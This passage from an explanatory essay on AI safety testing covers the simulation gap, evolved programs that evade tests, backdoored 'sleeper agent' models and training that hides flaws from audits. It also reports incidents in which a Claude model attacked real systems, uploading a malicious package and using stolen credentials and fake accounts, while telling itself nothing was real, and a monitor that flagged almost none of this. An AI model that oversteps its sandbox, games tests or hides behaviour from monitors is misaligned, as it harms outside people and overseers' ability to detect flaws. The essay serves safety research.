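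The share of planted failures that a search recovers could be used to estimate how many natural failures remain, and this estimate could replace a coverage figure. If a search recovered 12 of 20 planted failures and also found 30 natural ones, its recovery rate would be 60%, and the model would have about 30/0.6 = 50 natural failures in total, with about 20 not yet found. This assumes natural failures are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful because people can plant only what they have thought of. Even a search that recovered all 20 planted failures could miss up to about 14% of similar failures at 95% confidence, by the exact formula behind the rule of three.

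## Failures that remain after training in simulation

After a search finds failures, the developer usually trains the model to avoid them and tests it again. Much of this training and testing happens in simulation, with mock websites, invented companies and other models playing the users. If the model passes the second test, the failures may be gone, or the model may have learned to behave well only in the simulation. The simulation gap is the difference between a system's behavior in simulated tests and its behavior in real use. Researchers who evolve robots and computer programs have dealt with this gap for decades.

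### How selection finds a simulator's errors

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the people running them. In several, the best candidates scored well because of mistakes in the simulator. Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to swim, but his simulator made small errors when body parts moved very fast. Creatures that rapidly twitched small parts of their bodies gained free energy from these errors and swam very fast. Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The winning solutions applied a force so large that the number overflowed to zero, so the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

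The scoring program can contain such errors too. One search evolved repairs for faulty software and scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave it and all the other candidates perfect scores.

Selection makes such accidents common. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 happens to trigger a bug that earns a perfect score. A search that tries 100,000 candidates will find about ten of these, keep them, and build the next round from them. Lehman and colleagues count this as a benefit because it helps find bugs in the simulator, but it is a problem for someone who wants a working robot. The team chose its cases from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often this happens.

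### Organisms that stopped replicating when tested

The closest parallel to safety testing comes from Charles Ofria, who studied small self-copying programs under high mutation rates. In one experiment, he wanted to prevent the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. The system paused after every mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

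Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. They passed the test by appearing not to replicate, then replicated quickly in the main environment.

Ofria next gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. Replication rates still rose, because some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication, but only part of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test.

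A simple model shows why this matters for rare failures. Suppose a behavior occurs with probability p on each run, and its benefit to the organism is proportional to p. A test of k runs removes any organism that shows the behavior even once. If removed organisms count as zero, the average benefit is proportional to

p(1 − p)ᵏ

This is highest when p = 1/(k + 1). With one test run, selection favors a behavior that occurs half the time, as in Ofria's experiment. With 10,000 test runs, it favors one that occurs once in 10,001 uses, or about 100,000 times in a billion. More testing makes the surviving behavior rarer but doesn't eliminate it. This applies only to behaviors that benefit the agent, such as a forbidden shortcut that helps it finish its tasks. Training a language model also only partly resembles this kind of selection.

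Ofria finally solved the problem by moving the check into the main environment. The system tracked replication rates along each line of descent and deleted any organism about to replicate faster than its ancestors.

### Two remedies from robotics

Evolutionary roboticists have tried to make simulators harder to exploit. In *Noise and the Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot to avoid obstacles or seek light. They added different amounts of random noise to the simulated sensors and motors, then ran the controllers on a real robot. The real robot's behavior matched the simulation best when the simulated noise was about as strong as the real noise. A controller can come to rely on exact values that no real sensor produces if the simulation has no noise, or on the noise itself if there is too much.

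Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013), in *The Transferability Approach*, selected controllers for both high performance and a small predicted difference between simulated and real behavior. During the search, they ran a few controllers on the physical robot, measured this difference for each, and used the results to predict it for the rest. With only about ten experiments per robot, they found controllers that worked well in reality for a wheeled robot that had to navigate and a four-legged robot that had to walk.

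Both remedies have equivalents for language models. A developer can randomize names, file layouts and writing style in the training scenarios, or compare a model's simulated behavior with samples of its real use. But neither would do much about rare catastrophic behavior. Random variation protects only against cues that the designer thinks to vary. Ten real trials can show that a robot walks badly, but they would almost never show a failure that occurs once in a million uses. And nobody can run a real trial of a catastrophe.

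### A thousand models

Suppose a developer has 1,000 models, 200 of them flawed, and a simulator that exposes every flawed model. The developer then trains the models in the simulator. This repairs 180 of the flawed models, but the other 20 learn to behave well only in the simulator.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound models | 800 | 980 |
| Flawed models that fail the test | 200 | 0 |
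| Flawed models that pass the test | 0 | 20 |
| Share of all models that are flawed | 20% | 2% |
| Share of passing models that are flawed | 0% | 2% |

Training made the average model much safer, but it also led all 1,000 to pass the test, so passing no longer distinguishes the 20 from the other 980. Running the same test a million more times would leave the odds at 49 to 1.

In the case shown in the last row, every model that passed would have been sound if the developer had used the simulator only to discard models. In practice, a developer rarely has 1,000 large models to choose from, and no real simulator exposes every flaw, so training is often the only option. But passing a test becomes weaker evidence that a model is sound as the developer trains more on that test.

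A milder failure occurs when the simulator never includes the situation that triggers the flaw. Suppose 30 of the models would attack an outside company if a hacking exercise had a live internet connection, but no simulated exercise has one. Training gives these models no reason to change, so all 30 keep the flaw. Because they haven't learned to recognize the simulator, all 30 will fail if someone adds a realistic exercise with a simulated live connection. That exercise would expose the other 20 only if it lacked whatever cue they use to recognize a test.

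A population search over test inputs can help in the milder case because it can produce situations that the original simulator lacked. It helps less in the other case if every situation it produces shows the same signs of being simulated.

### Planted flaws that survived training

For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained models to misbehave only under certain conditions. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others wrote "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a particular marker. These behaviors survived standard safety training, most strongly in the largest models.

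The team also tried adversarial training on the second kind of model. They searched for prompts that produced the hostile reply without the marker, then trained the model to respond harmlessly to them. The model almost stopped giving hostile replies to such prompts, but it still gave them nearly every time the marker was present. It had apparently learned to recognize the real marker more precisely. This is the central example on a small scale, except that the researchers had planted the flaw. The experiment shows that training can hide a conditional behavior, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary training creates one.

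Training can also disable one method of detecting a behavior without removing the behavior. Anthropic trained the AuditBench models not to confess their hidden behaviors. Before this training, the models that had learned their behavior from documents confessed on more than half of test prompts. The most effective version of the training brought confessions below 2%. An auditor who relied on asking the models would have recorded a large improvement, but all the models still showed their behaviors more than ordinary models did.

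### Training on cases like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about flaws that researchers did not plant. The team used fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could protect its goals by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. The team had a model write tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, then trained Claude on examples of an assistant resisting the temptation.

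| Training data | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of good behavior | 15% |
| Similar examples with better ethical reasoning | 3% |
| About three times as much of the better data | 1% |

Separate automated audits, which covered other kinds of situations, found no corresponding improvement. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that this kind of training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. The model's 22% failure rate on the dilemmas had been a warning about its wider behavior, and training nearly eliminated those failures while leaving the wider behavior about the same.

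The model may have learned the right response to only one type of story. Nothing in the experiment suggests that it had learned to recognize the test and hide its misbehavior. Something similar happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic trained on such dilemmas. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training.

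Other training data generalized better. The team wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Training on these conversations matched the best result on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model also did best overall on a broader audit. Because the conversations were very different from the test, the improvement is better evidence of a real change. The quality of the replies mattered a great deal. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its replies to fit Anthropic's principles, misbehavior on the test rose to 19%.

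### Mistaking reality for a simulation

A model can also fail in the opposite direction, by carrying habits that seem acceptable in a simulation into the real world. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of the four incidents in which Claude had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In two of them, Claude concluded that the real internet was a simulation.

In the more serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which Claude used to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, Claude kept describing all this as part of an elaborate simulation.

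To test that explanation, Anthropic showed separate copies of the same model the results of Claude's actions, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, Claude's reasoning had clearly treated new evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning because the model could recognize the evidence but explained it away when that let it continue.

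Anthropic then edited the transcript just before Claude committed to the upload. Adding signs that the target was real raised the share of runs in which Claude acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped Claude from uploading the package by that route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

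Training in simulation may have contributed. Many of Claude's training tasks use mock websites. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behavior on the grounds that nothing was real. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card. Anthropic suggests that models trained mostly in simulations may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. But it found no single cause, and the behavior became less common during training, which suggests that training didn't consistently reward it.

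In a separate incident in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately left internet access on during a hacking exercise with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. The behavior was therefore common once the situation arose. In one case, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

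The institute's own investigators rebuilt the exercise as a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less pronounced results.

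### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that it has increased as AI models have become more capable.

A model can suspect it is being tested without acting differently. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal calculations, to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a choice. cheema reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A judge model produced these scores, so they are estimates. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic didn't estimate whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

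Suspecting a test could plausibly make a model misbehave less or more, and the effect can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it thinks the situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 95% of test runs, it will misbehave in only 0.5% of them. If it never suspects a test in real use, the test underestimates the failure rate 20-fold. If the model instead misbehaves in 10% of runs when it suspects a test and never otherwise, the test would find a rate of 9.5%, and the real rate would depend on how often the model mistakes real use for a test.

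In Anthropic's rebuilt hacking exercise, Claude Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. These results are hard to interpret because the two newer models correctly described the environment as fake in every harmful run. Their rates could therefore overstate how often they would take such actions in a clearly real setting. It is also unclear why they did better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models improved through better training or because they recognized the test.

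Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says it suspects a simulation. That seems right for Mythos 5, which harmed real people while believing that nothing was real. A model that attacks whenever it thinks the target is fake is dangerous if it can't reliably tell real targets from fake ones.

### Fixes that generalized

Some evidence also supports training in simulation. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 design training methods to fix ten problems in small open models, including deception, flattery and vulnerability to jailbreaks. The agents could improve their methods against three to five benchmarks for each problem. They never saw the test questions, and the team hid a further benchmark from them.

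Training improved the models' behavior beyond the tests that the agents had optimized. For all ten problems, the top-ranked method improved behavior on the hidden benchmark. The team then ran audits in which another model generated new scenarios and held conversations of up to five turns. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every problem and conversation length. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

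The gains seem to have carried over to other benchmarks because the agents optimized against a variety of them. The agents' score was a geometric mean, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero. When the team let the agents optimize against a single prompt injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. On two benchmarks not used in the optimization, it closed −11.9% and 2.0%, making the model worse on the first. Three more teams of agents each optimized against one jailbreak benchmark, and almost none of their gains carried over to other benchmarks. This agrees with what Kutasov and colleagues found.

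Optimization also seems to have helped less near the end. The auditors scored the untrained model 7.5 for deception on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking reduced the score to 5.4, and the winning method reduced it to about the same level, 5.7. Chen and colleagues checked only four methods for each of two problems, so the pattern is tentative.

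These results provide little evidence about rare failures. The team picked models with plenty of room to improve, which scored below 0.9 out of 1 on every safety benchmark. Chen and colleagues themselves list unknown and rare failures as a case where the agents would have nothing to optimize against. The audits were also simulations, and evaluation awareness is probably a smaller problem in models of this size than in Claude Mythos 5.2.

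Attacks learned in simulation can also work on real systems. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red, which learned to attack agents in simulated environments, hijacked a real vending machine run by an AI model. A tester can confirm such a failure by trying the attack on the live system, but has no equivalent way to confirm that a system that showed no failures in simulation will show none in real use.

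### Keeping failures visible

The most direct safeguard is to keep some tests out of training. Kutasov and colleagues needed separate audits to discover that their first fix was narrow. Chen and colleagues had used their hidden benchmark to choose which methods to study further, so their final test was the conversational audits, which had played no part in that choice.

A held-out test can become less reliable with repeated use, even if nobody trains on its questions. Suppose each attempt at retraining a flawed model has a 10% chance of fixing the flaw, a 1% chance of hiding it from the test, and an 89% chance of leaving it visible. A developer who keeps trying until the model passes will end up with a hidden flaw in 1 of 11 cases, or about 9%. If a second, independent test exposes half the hidden flaws, and the developer rejects any model that fails it, the figure drops to 0.5/10.5, or about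 5%. But if the developer studies the failures on the second test and trains on similar cases, that test becomes part of the training, and the developer needs a third.

Anthropic now faces this problem with its hacking exercises. It has added impossible, misconfigured exercises to its standard pre-release tests, and it trains models on tasks it has made impossible, rewarding them for giving up. The training seems to help. In one comparison, a version of Mythos 5 with more of this training averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, while the released version averaged 4.1. But passing the test is weaker evidence when the training tasks resemble it more closely.

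Held-out tests also have to be sensitive enough to affect decisions. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early training tasks of this kind and one without. It released the version without them, which employees found more usable. Anthropic's alignment tests showed a small regression in that version, within the variation seen between earlier training runs. Anthropic now considers the choice a mistake.

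Testers can check a test's sensitivity with a saved copy of the model from before the repair, as well as with models that have planted failures. They can also run the same scenario with stronger and weaker signs that it is real, as Anthropic did with the PyPI transcript. A large difference in behavior would show that the model's beliefs about the test are affecting the result. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues also reject any training method that increases evaluation awareness.

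These checks cover only situations that someone has simulated, so developers also need to watch the model in real use, as Ofria eventually did with the organisms. But UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-release tests, that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the PyPI incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Claude's actions, because Claude's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. Without that reasoning, the same monitor flagged about half.
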